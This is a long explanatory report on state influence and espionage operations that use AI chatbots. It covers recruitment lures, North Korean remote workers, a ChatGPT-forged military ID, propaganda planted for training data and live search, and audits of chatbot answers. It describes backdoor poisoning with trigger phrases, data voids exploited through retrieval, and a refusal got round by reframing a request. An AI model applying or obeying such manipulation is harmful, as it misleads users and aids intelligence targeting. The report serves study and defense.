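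The users also asked where federal offices were, which states had the most federal agencies and officials, which forums American economists and finance professionals use, and what hosts at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, had covered in past interviews. ChatGPT answered from public sources. One user, who claimed to be a beginner with computers, asked for simple instructions for installing FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, and especially for using its live mode. ChatGPT answered from the program's public documentation. The user may have wanted live face-swapping so that an operator could join a video call as the invented consultant, but OpenAI did not report that anyone tried this.

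OpenAI found no evidence that any target replied, and could not establish whether the users had sent the emails. It described recruitment by an adversary as only a possible intention, partly because some requests looked like ordinary hiring. The false company makes an innocent explanation unlikely, but either an intelligence service or a private firm that sells information could have written the emails, and OpenAI did not name an organization.

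Nimbus Hub's users chose people and wrote to them individually, whereas the recruiters described in the Five Eyes bulletin post advertisements and wait for applicants. Writing to individuals takes more work per target, so a language model helps more with it.

### "VAGue Focus" and its European disguise

In June 2025, OpenAI reported a similar case with a closer connection to Europe. The users, also probably in China, posed as employees of Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and Visionary Advisory Group (VAG). They publicly presented Focus Lens News as an independent European outlet, but elsewhere described it as a cover for collecting intelligence. VAG, supposedly a geopolitical consultancy in Turkey, had the Chinese characters for "contact us" in the menu of the English version of its website.

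OpenAI saw the users translate messages from Chinese into English. In one set of instructions, VAG was willing to pay $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic and financial policy. Other messages offered money for classified documents, which makes their purpose much clearer than that of the Nimbus Hub emails. Some of the group's messages appeared on X as public replies to journalists and researchers. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone received the offers of payment, and judging by the users' prompts, few targets seem to have answered.

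The same users wrote posts and biographies for fake journalists and analysts on X, so the group was running an influence operation as well as seeking sources. In what looked like marketing material, they claimed to use machine learning to find influential people and fake social media campaigns to recruit informants. OpenAI found only nine X accounts and one website. The largest account had 17,000 followers, but it was created in 2014, had previously used another name and had gone years without posting, so the operators had probably taken it over.

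OpenAI describes the operation as aimed at the United States and Europe, but the subjects it mentions are American, including a letter to a US senator about a nomination. It does not identify any European official the group approached. The group may have used Europe mainly as a disguise, expecting Americans to be less wary of a European journalist than a Chinese one. The group did use a model, but possibly not against Europeans.

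### The European warnings

On November 18, 2025, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned members of Parliament and their staff that Chinese intelligence officers were trying to recruit people with access to sensitive information. PBS, the American public broadcaster, reported that the alert cited the LinkedIn profiles of two women, Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. Security minister Dan Jarvis said economists, think tank consultants and government officials had also been targets. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

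The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK as MI5 issues spy alert* says MI5 believed the two profiles belonged to legitimate headhunters working for Chinese intelligence, and does not mention AI. If so, the operation had less use for AI than Nimbus Hub did, because real headhunters don't need an invented career or a fake photo. They might still use a chatbot to write their messages, but many honest recruiters do too, so this would not be evidence of spying.

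News reports sometimes mention AI when the official warnings they cover do not. Semafor, an American news site, wrote that the Five Eyes bulletin reflected concern that Beijing was using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers, but the bulletin does not mention AI. The five agencies may have told journalists more than they published. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* describes thousands of advertisements, but a small office could have produced them without AI by posting the same few texts repeatedly.

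Germany's domestic intelligence service warned political and business leaders in November 2026 about honey traps, in which a foreign service uses romance to spy on a target, according to the German news report *Verfassungsschutz warnt vor Honigfallen für Topmanager* (2026). AI could plausibly help with this. OpenAI observed scammers, very likely in Cambodia, using ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to keep up flirtatious conversations with Indonesian men, apparently hundreds at a time. The use of AI in the honey traps Germany warned about is still an assumption.

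The evidence from Taiwan is also weak. GoLaxy's files on politicians would help a recruiter, but the leaked papers describe propaganda, and no public evidence connects the files to a spying case. There also seems to be no published case in Taiwan or South Korea in which investigators showed that a language model helped someone recruit an official.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea can get inside foreign companies by having its own IT workers take remote jobs under false identities, without recruiting anyone already there. The workers send their pay home, in breach of international sanctions, and can also steal data.

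In its June 2025 report, OpenAI described accounts whose behavior matched these schemes, though it could not determine the users' nationality. A core group tried to automate writing résumés for particular job advertisements, with invented work histories and references. It also recruited people in the United States to receive company laptops, so that workers elsewhere could control the laptops remotely. A second group, probably contractors and some apparently in Africa, used ChatGPT to answer application questions, complete coding tests and respond during live interviews. Some users wanted software that would move the mouse or keep a laptop awake, presumably to make the employer think someone was sitting at it.

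Language models may have given these workers skills they lacked. According to a summary by the South Korean security company Genians, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that many of them could hardly have passed technical interviews or kept their jobs without AI, because their programming or professional English was too weak. A spy who drafts one email could hire a translator instead, but an impostor in a software job needs help all day.

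A joint statement published by South Korea's foreign ministry also describes North Korean IT workers using AI tools and foreign helpers to hide their identities. OpenAI did not name the employers, so its report doesn't show how many were in Europe or Asia. OpenAI observed the use of ChatGPT but inferred the link to North Korea from behavior.

### The forged military identity card

In July 2025 someone in South Korea received an email that appeared to come from a defense institution, asking them to review a draft identity card for military officials. The card was a fake made with ChatGPT. Researchers at Genians discovered the attack, and Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported their findings.

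Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025) describes an email that led to a compressed file with the recipient's real name in its title. Inside was a shortcut that, when opened, downloaded a decoy picture of a military identity card along with malware that could steal data and let the attackers control the computer. Genians attributed the picture to ChatGPT based on metadata, the descriptive information stored inside an image file. ChatGPT refuses direct requests to copy a military identity card, but Genians noted that its answer can depend on how the user presents the request.

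This is strong inferred use because the researchers had the file but not the account that made it. They did not report whether a model also wrote the email. In its press release, Genians (2025) linked the attackers to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. The malware supports a connection to earlier attacks because it contained the odd labels "Start_juice" and "Eextract_juice", which Genians had also found in a February attack whose senders posed as a South Korean institute for research on unification.

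The same malware had appeared in June in fake security alerts sent to activists, journalists and scholars who work on North Korea. Those emails contained no forged card, so ChatGPT improved the bait in July but was not essential to the attack. Some of the attackers' emails also advertised a fake AI feature for managing an inbox.

### When research becomes hacking

Operators also use ChatGPT to gather information about institutions and the people around them. Observed examples include the requests for federal offices and the Russian group's questions about German activists and bloggers. In another case from June 2025, Chinese operators posing as Americans asked for code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for help working out people's characteristics and affiliations.

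None of this research requires breaking into anything. A diplomat or a journalist might ask many of the same questions, so a provider can recognize the purpose only from the user's other activity. Research becomes cyber espionage when the user wants access to information its owner has not made public. The "VAGue Focus" users came closer to this when they asked basic questions about hacking tools, and they received general explanations.

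OpenAI linked other ChatGPT accounts to the infrastructure of Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two hacking groups that outside investigators have attributed to China. Some users searched public sources for information on US Special Operations Command, the locations of satellite ground terminals and how government identity cards work. Others wanted scripts to guess passwords or scan servers for ways in, or help running DeepSeek on their own machines. One was writing a tool for influence operations, software that would make a fleet of Android phones post and like content on Facebook, TikTok and other platforms.

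OpenAI found no sign that its models gave these users abilities they could not have gotten elsewhere. The targets it named were again mostly American, so the case reveals little about how Chinese hackers study ministries in Europe or Asia.

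## Can planted propaganda change what chatbots say?

Planted propaganda can change what chatbots say, but mostly in narrow conditions. A chatbot is most likely to repeat it when searching the web for a subject that almost nobody else has covered. When plenty of reliable reporting exists, chatbots usually reject false claims. It is much less certain that anyone has changed a model's answers by getting propaganda into its training data. Both tactics are forms of LLM grooming, but they work quite differently.

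### How a web page gets into training data

Developers take much of their training text from public archives of the web. The best known is Common Crawl, whose crawler (a program that follows links and saves pages) produces releases of roughly two billion items each. Developers extract the plain text from the saved pages, filter out duplicates, unwanted languages and pages that look like spam, and train the model on the rest. Fine-tuning then turns the model into an assistant and can weaken what it learned earlier.

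Planted text reaches a model's training data only if it gets through every step of collection and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often fake comments left under other people's articles would get through. They simulated the attack on saved pages, without posting on live websites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, a filter for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, these rates give 0.13%, or about one attempt in 750.

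Propagandists can publish on their own websites instead of in comment sections, but a developer can exclude a whole website from training data by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that its developers removed websites under EU sanctions and the Pravda network from their Russian training text.

### How a web page gets into a live search

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers in fewer steps through live search than through training. The chatbot's software turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, the software copies text from some of them into the model's input, and the model writes an answer, usually with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A propagandist needs only one page that ranks well for one query, and that page can affect answers as soon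 as a search engine lists it, whereas text planted for training cannot have an effect until a developer next trains a model.

According to *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), more than 50 companies sell services that help clients appear in AI answers, a practice known as generative engine optimization. Carl Miller, who led research on the subject for the British think tank Demos, argues that propagandists have adopted the same techniques.

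A provider can block a known propaganda site from a chatbot's live search, but removing something a model has learned is harder. Citations are an imperfect guide to what influenced an answer, because a chatbot can cite a page to rebut it or use a page without citing it.

### The Pravda network and its missing readers

In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, which it called Portal Kombat. The network's operators mostly collect material from pro-Kremlin sources, translate it in bulk and republish it on websites for different countries and languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the network has more than 190 websites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, estimated about 6,000 a day for that year. ISD later found as many as 23,000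 a day, according to the news site Pulse Z.

Few people read these sites, which is the main reason to think they exist for machines. A crawler can read 10,000 articles a day. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, adds that the English site gives crawlers a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy to copy. DFRLab concludes that the operators "almost certainly" intend to shape language models' answers. EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project for countering Russian disinformation, states this as fact.

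There are other explanations. Ordinary publishers also use sitemaps so that search engines will list their pages. The operators may be paid by volume, or want to show their superiors a large output. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. They also note that the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Operators who wanted to exploit gaps in what chatbots can find would probably choose more obscure stories.

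The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* quotes leaked documents that state a goal to "create an alternative information ecosystem" and shape what AI systems will later "know" about Ukraine and NATO. The documents are better evidence of intent than a sitemap because they show that somebody planned to influence AI systems. But the goal would fit CopyCop's imitation newspapers as well as the Pravda network, so the intent behind Pravda is still an inference from how its sites behave. The inference is reasonable because such a large network makes little sense if it is meant only for human readers.

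Evidence that someone tried to influence chatbots doesn't show that the attempt worked. In a UTS (2025) article, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney asked whether Russia was really grooming AI or whether the public was "in the middle of a moral panic". The article mentioned reports that Russians had tried to influence chatbots before elections in Australia and Japan.

### How much of it is in Common Crawl?

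DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the English-language Pravda site. It found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, but a single Common Crawl release is still 50,000 times larger than that.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 8.26 million English pages from Russia's open state media in FineWeb, a large public collection of training text made from Common Crawl. That is about 200 times DFRLab's count of Pravda pages, though the two counts are not quite comparable. Li and colleagues covered 12 years and counted a page again each time a new release included it, but they counted only pages that had passed FineWeb's filters, while DFRLab counted unfiltered pages.

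DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorized propaganda from the archive. This version of Meta's model lacks the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. The researchers gave it the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it could produce the rest. They couldn't test the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Results for older material varied.

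- The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times that year.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Doppelganger operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from the GLASSBRIDGE sites, the Chinese network that includes the two firms linked to the fake Korean newspapers. These sites load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive holds empty pages.
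- It did reproduce a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Paid press releases on the GLASSBRIDGE sites don't depend on JavaScript.

Saving a page in the archive is not enough for a model to memorize it. The number of copies the archive holds probably matters more, which would favor one article copied by many sites over thousands of different articles. Incidental features of a site's design also matter.

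A model that can recite RT's article may still answer correctly when someone asks about the laboratories, because its training data included rebuttals too. A model could also absorb the gist of propaganda without being able to recite any of it. DFRLab wrote that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers about Russian foreign policy, but its own tests don't support that much confidence, especially since 10,000 Doppelganger pages left no trace that it could find.

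### How few documents can change a model?

Much of the alarm about planted propaganda comes from a finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed a few poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. 100 documents were not enough, but with 250, every model learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, and the 250 made up 0.00016% of its training text.

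By this standard, an operator using Graf and colleagues' comment method would need about 190,000 attempts, which automated tools could manage. The 40,000 Pravda pages already in Common Crawl would be 160 times the 250 that the experiment required.

But the experiment tested something much easier than changing a political view. A made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the training text, so no other text affects how the model responds to it. A claim about bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine competes with every news report, encyclopedia entry and fact-check that contradicts it. The propagandist also needs to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, which contain no secret phrase. Even in the easier case, the effect could fade. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened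 the effect.

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to propaganda by trying to make models prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained between 0.001% and 0.1% poisoned text. Models of every size gave a higher probability to sentences that favored the chosen company. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and those with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%.

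Today's chatbots are far larger than any of these models. If the trend continues, fine-tuning would remove most of a planted preference from them, but nobody seems to have tested this at that size. The dose matters too. If each of the 40,000 Pravda pages held 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would make up about 0.0003% of the 15 trillion tokens in the English part of FineWeb, roughly a quarter of the smallest dose that Graf and colleagues tried.

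False text can affect a model more when it is concentrated. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested the effect of updating an existing model by training it further on false text. One model correctly answered that hockey players hit a puck, but after the poisoning it answered "ball". At the highest dose, the preference shifted visibly after about 100,000 tokens, and it tended to flip suddenly. The hockey example involves a simple fact, though, and a developer is unlikely to choose to update a model on concentrated falsehoods about one subject.

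The strongest evidence that training text can change a model's political answers comes from a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data and showed that further training on such material made a model more favorable to the Chinese government. State media publish this material in huge quantities, mainly for Chinese readers. Enough propaganda can therefore change a model's political answers, but no one has shown that a covert network has planted enough to do so.

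### Why two audits reached opposite conclusions

There is far more evidence on the answers themselves. The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. It asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that a third of the answers repeated the claims. An earlier NewsGuard audit, from July 2024, found a rate of 31.75% for stories linked to Storm-1516, according to Lawfare.

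Alyukov and colleagues, writing in a Harvard journal in October 2025, found much less evidence that planted propaganda changes chatbots' answers. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each chatbot each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

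Their breakdown by type of question explains much of the difference.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 questions) | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit (5 questions) | Did Azov fighters burn an effigy of Trump? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details close to Pravda's own stories (5 questions) | Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

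All 34 citations came from five of the 13 questions. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to three of these questions. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. An audit of Copilot on the same day would have found a citation rate of 100% if it used only those three questions and 0% if it used only the widely debunked claims.

The two teams also counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, wrote some of them to get around chatbots' safeguards, and counted answers as repeating a claim even when they identified it as disinformation. NewsGuard's testers pose as users such as a voter or a worried parent to reflect how people really use chatbots, according to Lawfare. NewsGuard's figure is better read as the result of a stress test than as the share of false answers that an ordinary user would see. The Harvard figure isn't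 that share either, since 13 questions can't represent everything people ask.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which so little reliable text exists that poor sources fill the search results. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions, but it turned up only where mainstream outlets had written little.

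This is good evidence that the network hasn't broadly changed what chatbots answer. It is weaker evidence against grooming through live search, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story. Reputable newspapers don't report on things that never happened, so early searches for the story will mostly return pages from the people who invented it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network doesn't seem to target such gaps. They may be right about the operators' plans, but a chatbot would repeat the claim whether or not the operators targeted the gap deliberately.

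Gemini gave about 14 of the study's 21 false answers but never cited the Pravda network. Its errors could have come from training, other websites or a bad guess, and the study can't show which.

### The audits of 2026

Those audits tested models that companies have since replaced. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard ran another test with the American public broadcaster NPR, using 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

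NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. Chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results challenged them least often, though the two companies' summaries differed. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most of them. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions in normal use, a fair criticism of every audit of this kind.

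Some failures were partial. When asked about a fabricated report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France, Meta's chatbot credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, the chatbot added that it could not find official confirmation.

Demos studied a single operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the sanctioned Russian group that accused Moldova's ruling party of planning to rig the vote. It collected 3,000 answers from five models. Miller writes that 16.6% of the answers advanced the group's aim, and another 30.9% discussed the claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. About 52% refuted the claims, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The answers cited the group's material through 437 different links, so one source could look like many. Demos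 found that 98% of the group's pages it examined allowed AI crawlers to copy their text without limit.

The highest rate comes from an audit that asked only about data voids, in this case claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites and had little or no mainstream coverage. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates disinformation risk, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a French model, about these claims. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

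The chatbots did not always present the claims they repeated as true. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one, or about 34% of all its answers. Claude did so in 28%, or about 20% of all its answers. Claude also flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, compared with 20% for Mistral. One question was whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude cited the Russian Defense Ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral got the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence that Russia had taken the village to stating as fact that it had.

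GDI suggests that providers keep a list of propaganda sites to exclude from live search, and it tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference). Claude may have found the claims on other sites that repeated them, or the wording of the question may have suggested the answer.

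In these audits, chatbots repeated propaganda claims at rates from 5% to 70%. The rates seem to vary mainly because some questions were more obscure than others. Differences between the models and in what counted as repeating a claim also contributed. None of the audits measured what users actually ask, which only the providers know.

### The language of the question

Data voids can't explain all of the propaganda sources in chatbots' answers. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, collected 18,263 answers to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found that 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. For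 Sweden's election that year, the figure for answers in Russian was 20.9%.

The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these hostile citations. Nearly all the rest went to overt Russian state media and institutions. The hostile citations appeared most often on well-documented topics, the opposite of what the data void explanation predicts, and their number did not rise as the election approached. The researchers concluded that they resulted mostly from how the assistants choose sources, rather than from a campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified Russian state sources as such. For Latvia's Russian speakers, the language of the question mattered far more than any covert network.

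Other European tests point the same way.

- ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources it attributed to the Russian state, and questions with a pro-Russian slant produced more of them.
- A much smaller test, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), put four questions to five free chatbots. Four of the chatbots cited Russian-funded or pro-Kremlin sites, Grok most of all.
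- Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users in the EU access to sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

State media have an advantage because many newspapers in democracies charge readers or block AI crawlers, while Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Qatari state outlets do neither, as FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out. Li and colleagues found that, among state and public media pages in the English training data they studied, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, as independent public broadcasters opted out of web crawling. These figures count Voice of America as government-controlled, following a 2025 reclassification. Under an older classification,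 the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds still make up only about 0.2% of the English pages.

State media make up a larger share of web text in smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the text that Li and colleagues examined in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 7.0% in Serbian written in Latin script. Almost all of the Serbian state media text comes from controlled outlets. A government that dominates a small language online can openly shape the text that models are trained on in that language.

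Li and colleagues also tested how state media affect live search. They gave four models questions about 251 disputed territories, along with articles from the countries claiming them. A country's state media shifted the answers toward that country's claim, and its English-language articles, which target foreigners, had the largest effect. When the researchers mixed articles from all the claimants, the answers became more consistent across languages but moved further from Wikipedia's account. The models were fairly old and the researchers gave them only state media, so the experiment shows a risk more than a typical result.

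Solomon Messing, who worked with Waight on the *Nature* paper, has since repeated its main tests on current models. The pattern still held across 38 countries; the less free a country's press, the more pro-government the answers were in its language compared with English (a correlation of −0.89). Every model he tested also gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A Taiwanese user who asks in Chinese may therefore get a more pro-Beijing answer than an American who asks the same question in English, although these comparisons did not separate Taiwan's Chinese from the mainland's.

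Chatbots can still flag Chinese propaganda about Taiwan. When NPR's researchers asked ChatGPT in English how many people had signed a petition for the Taiwanese president's resignation, it warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

### Official positions in Chinese-made models

Some models repeat a government's views because of who made them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Two months later, Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported that five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, followed Beijing's line on Taiwan's status. Both governments have an interest in discouraging the use of Chinese models, but independent researchers have reported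 similar results. In Messing's comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both Chinese and English, though the judge was another language model.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes how Chinese models that interpret images have moved from refusing to discuss sensitive subjects toward presenting them in the state's terms. This reframing is harder for users to notice than a refusal.

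It is less clear whether the developers are trying to persuade foreigners. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found DeepSeek 40 percentage points more biased in English than in Chinese. If the bias came only from Chinese training text, it should have been worse in Chinese. The researchers suggest someone may have tuned the English answers as propaganda for foreigners, but they call this speculative. Messing found DeepSeek overwhelmingly favorable to China in both languages, so the gap may depend on the version of the model or the questions.

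DeepSeek's bias is censorship at source, because its developers work under Chinese rules that require public AI services to respect official ideology. It isn't grooming, in which an outsider manipulates a model without its developer's consent. The company doesn't hide that it is Chinese, and nobody has to plant anything on the web to produce the bias.

Models made elsewhere can also avoid criticizing governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that some of the most widely used models were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free speech. American developers have no duty to obey those governments' censors, so this pattern in their models more likely comes from the training text and the developers' own caution.

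Blocking propaganda sites can't remove a position that the developer put into the model, but a user who knows where the model comes from can choose a different model. That is harder with an open-weight model, because another company can build it into its own product, and people using that product may never learn whose model it runs on.

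## Do these operations reach people or change their minds?

Most operations that investigators have exposed reached few people, and nobody has shown that any of them changed the result of an election. A few reached large audiences, usually through accounts that already had many followers. In experiments, a language model can shift people's opinions in a conversation of a few minutes, but the researchers pay the participants. When one team hid the persuasion in everyday chatbot use, the effect was about a tenth as large.

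### Output, views, belief and behavior

Reports on influence operations often quote large numbers that measure different things. CopyCop's 19,000 articles a month are a measure of output. The 25 million views that Doublethink Lab counted for 100 accounts in Taiwan are better evidence of reach. Neither number shows that anyone changed their mind, and people who change their minds don't always act on it.

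| What changed | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Numbers of posts, articles or accounts | Whether anyone saw them |
| Views | View counts, shares and comments | Whether the viewers were real people, read the post or agreed with it |
| Belief | Surveys of people who saw a message and people who didn't | Whether the change lasts or affects what people do |
| Behavior | Votes, donations and signatures | Whether the message was the cause, unless there is a comparison group |

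Olejnik and colleagues measure the effect of their simulated campaigns directly by running each one again without the operators and comparing how far the artificial public moved. They don't treat the result as an estimate of real-world persuasion. A real campaign happens only once, so outsiders usually have to rely on counts of posts and views.

### One prompt, six tweets

The best evidence about why some posts get more views than others comes from a case OpenAI called "Fish Food", which involved ChatGPT users linked to the Russian network Rybar. They wrote posts in Russian, English and Spanish for Rybar's own accounts and website, and made promotional clips with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

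The main user once got seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared link to Rybar. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from one with 827. OpenAI concluded that an account's follower count probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the tweet.

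One person and one model produced all the tweets at the same moment, so this comparison resembles an experiment, but nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, and the operators may have saved the best one for the biggest account. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views, so followers alone don't explain the difference. The wording or X's recommendations may have helped. Since AI wrote every tweet, it's impossible to tell from this comparison whether a human propagandist would have done better.

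The conclusion is still plausible, and the user's sales material supports it. The user had ChatGPT translate a list of services Rybar could offer clients, including running X and Telegram accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and providing a network of amplifiers. Most of these services distribute text, which a language model can't do alone. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the six accounts.

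In August 2025 the same user also gave ChatGPT an article from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar. The article accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. ChatGPT wrote a set of comments on it, and three Telegram channels each posted one with a link to the article. Someone who followed all three would have seen what looked like separate recommendations of the same story. OpenAI did not see any mainstream news outlet repeat the operation's material.

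### How far the other operations spread

OpenAI placed Rybar at the top of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI's other 2026 ratings show that the scale only loosely tracks audience size.

| Operation | Rating | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese posts against American trade and technology policy | 1 | Little or no visible engagement for most posts |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Low 3 | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
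| Rybar, Russia | Top of 3 | From 57 to more than 150,000 views within one batch of tweets |
| Defense of the Russian "cult leader" in Argentina | Low 4 | Typically under ten reactions per Facebook post |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" and related Pages in Africa | Low 4 | About 3,000 followers for one Page, almost none for three others |

The Argentine and African operations rank above Rybar only because news sites ran their articles, and the number of people who read them there is unknown.

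OpenAI reported that the Chinese operators behind "Tech and Tariffs" also asked ChatGPT for text in Italian, Japanese and, for readers in Taiwan, Traditional Chinese. Nothing suggests that many Taiwanese read the text written for them.

The operators' own figures also show little engagement. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese police recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. Internal reports like this tend to exaggerate, so the true number is unlikely to be much higher. In the campaign against Takaichi, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI examined had more than four views.

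An operation that targets one person can do harm with few views. The same user claimed that harassment had led dissidents to lose followers, post less or give up entirely. OpenAI could not verify all of this, and three of the targeted X accounts were still active at the end of November 2025.

### A Russian site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles on DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, from before and after its operators began to use a language model. The comparison is rare evidence of what a language model adds to a real operation. Like CopyCop's sites, DC Weekly mixed a few invented scandals with a large amount of borrowed news. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated one of these scandals, the false claim that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

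Until September 2023 the operators copied articles, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the original source's name with DC Weekly's. On September 20 they stopped copying and began publishing reworded articles from Fox News and Russian state media. One included a note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3. Other leaked notes showed that the operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

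Wack and colleagues analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier months. The articles also covered more subjects. Their entropy, a score that rises as text spreads more evenly across topics, went from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

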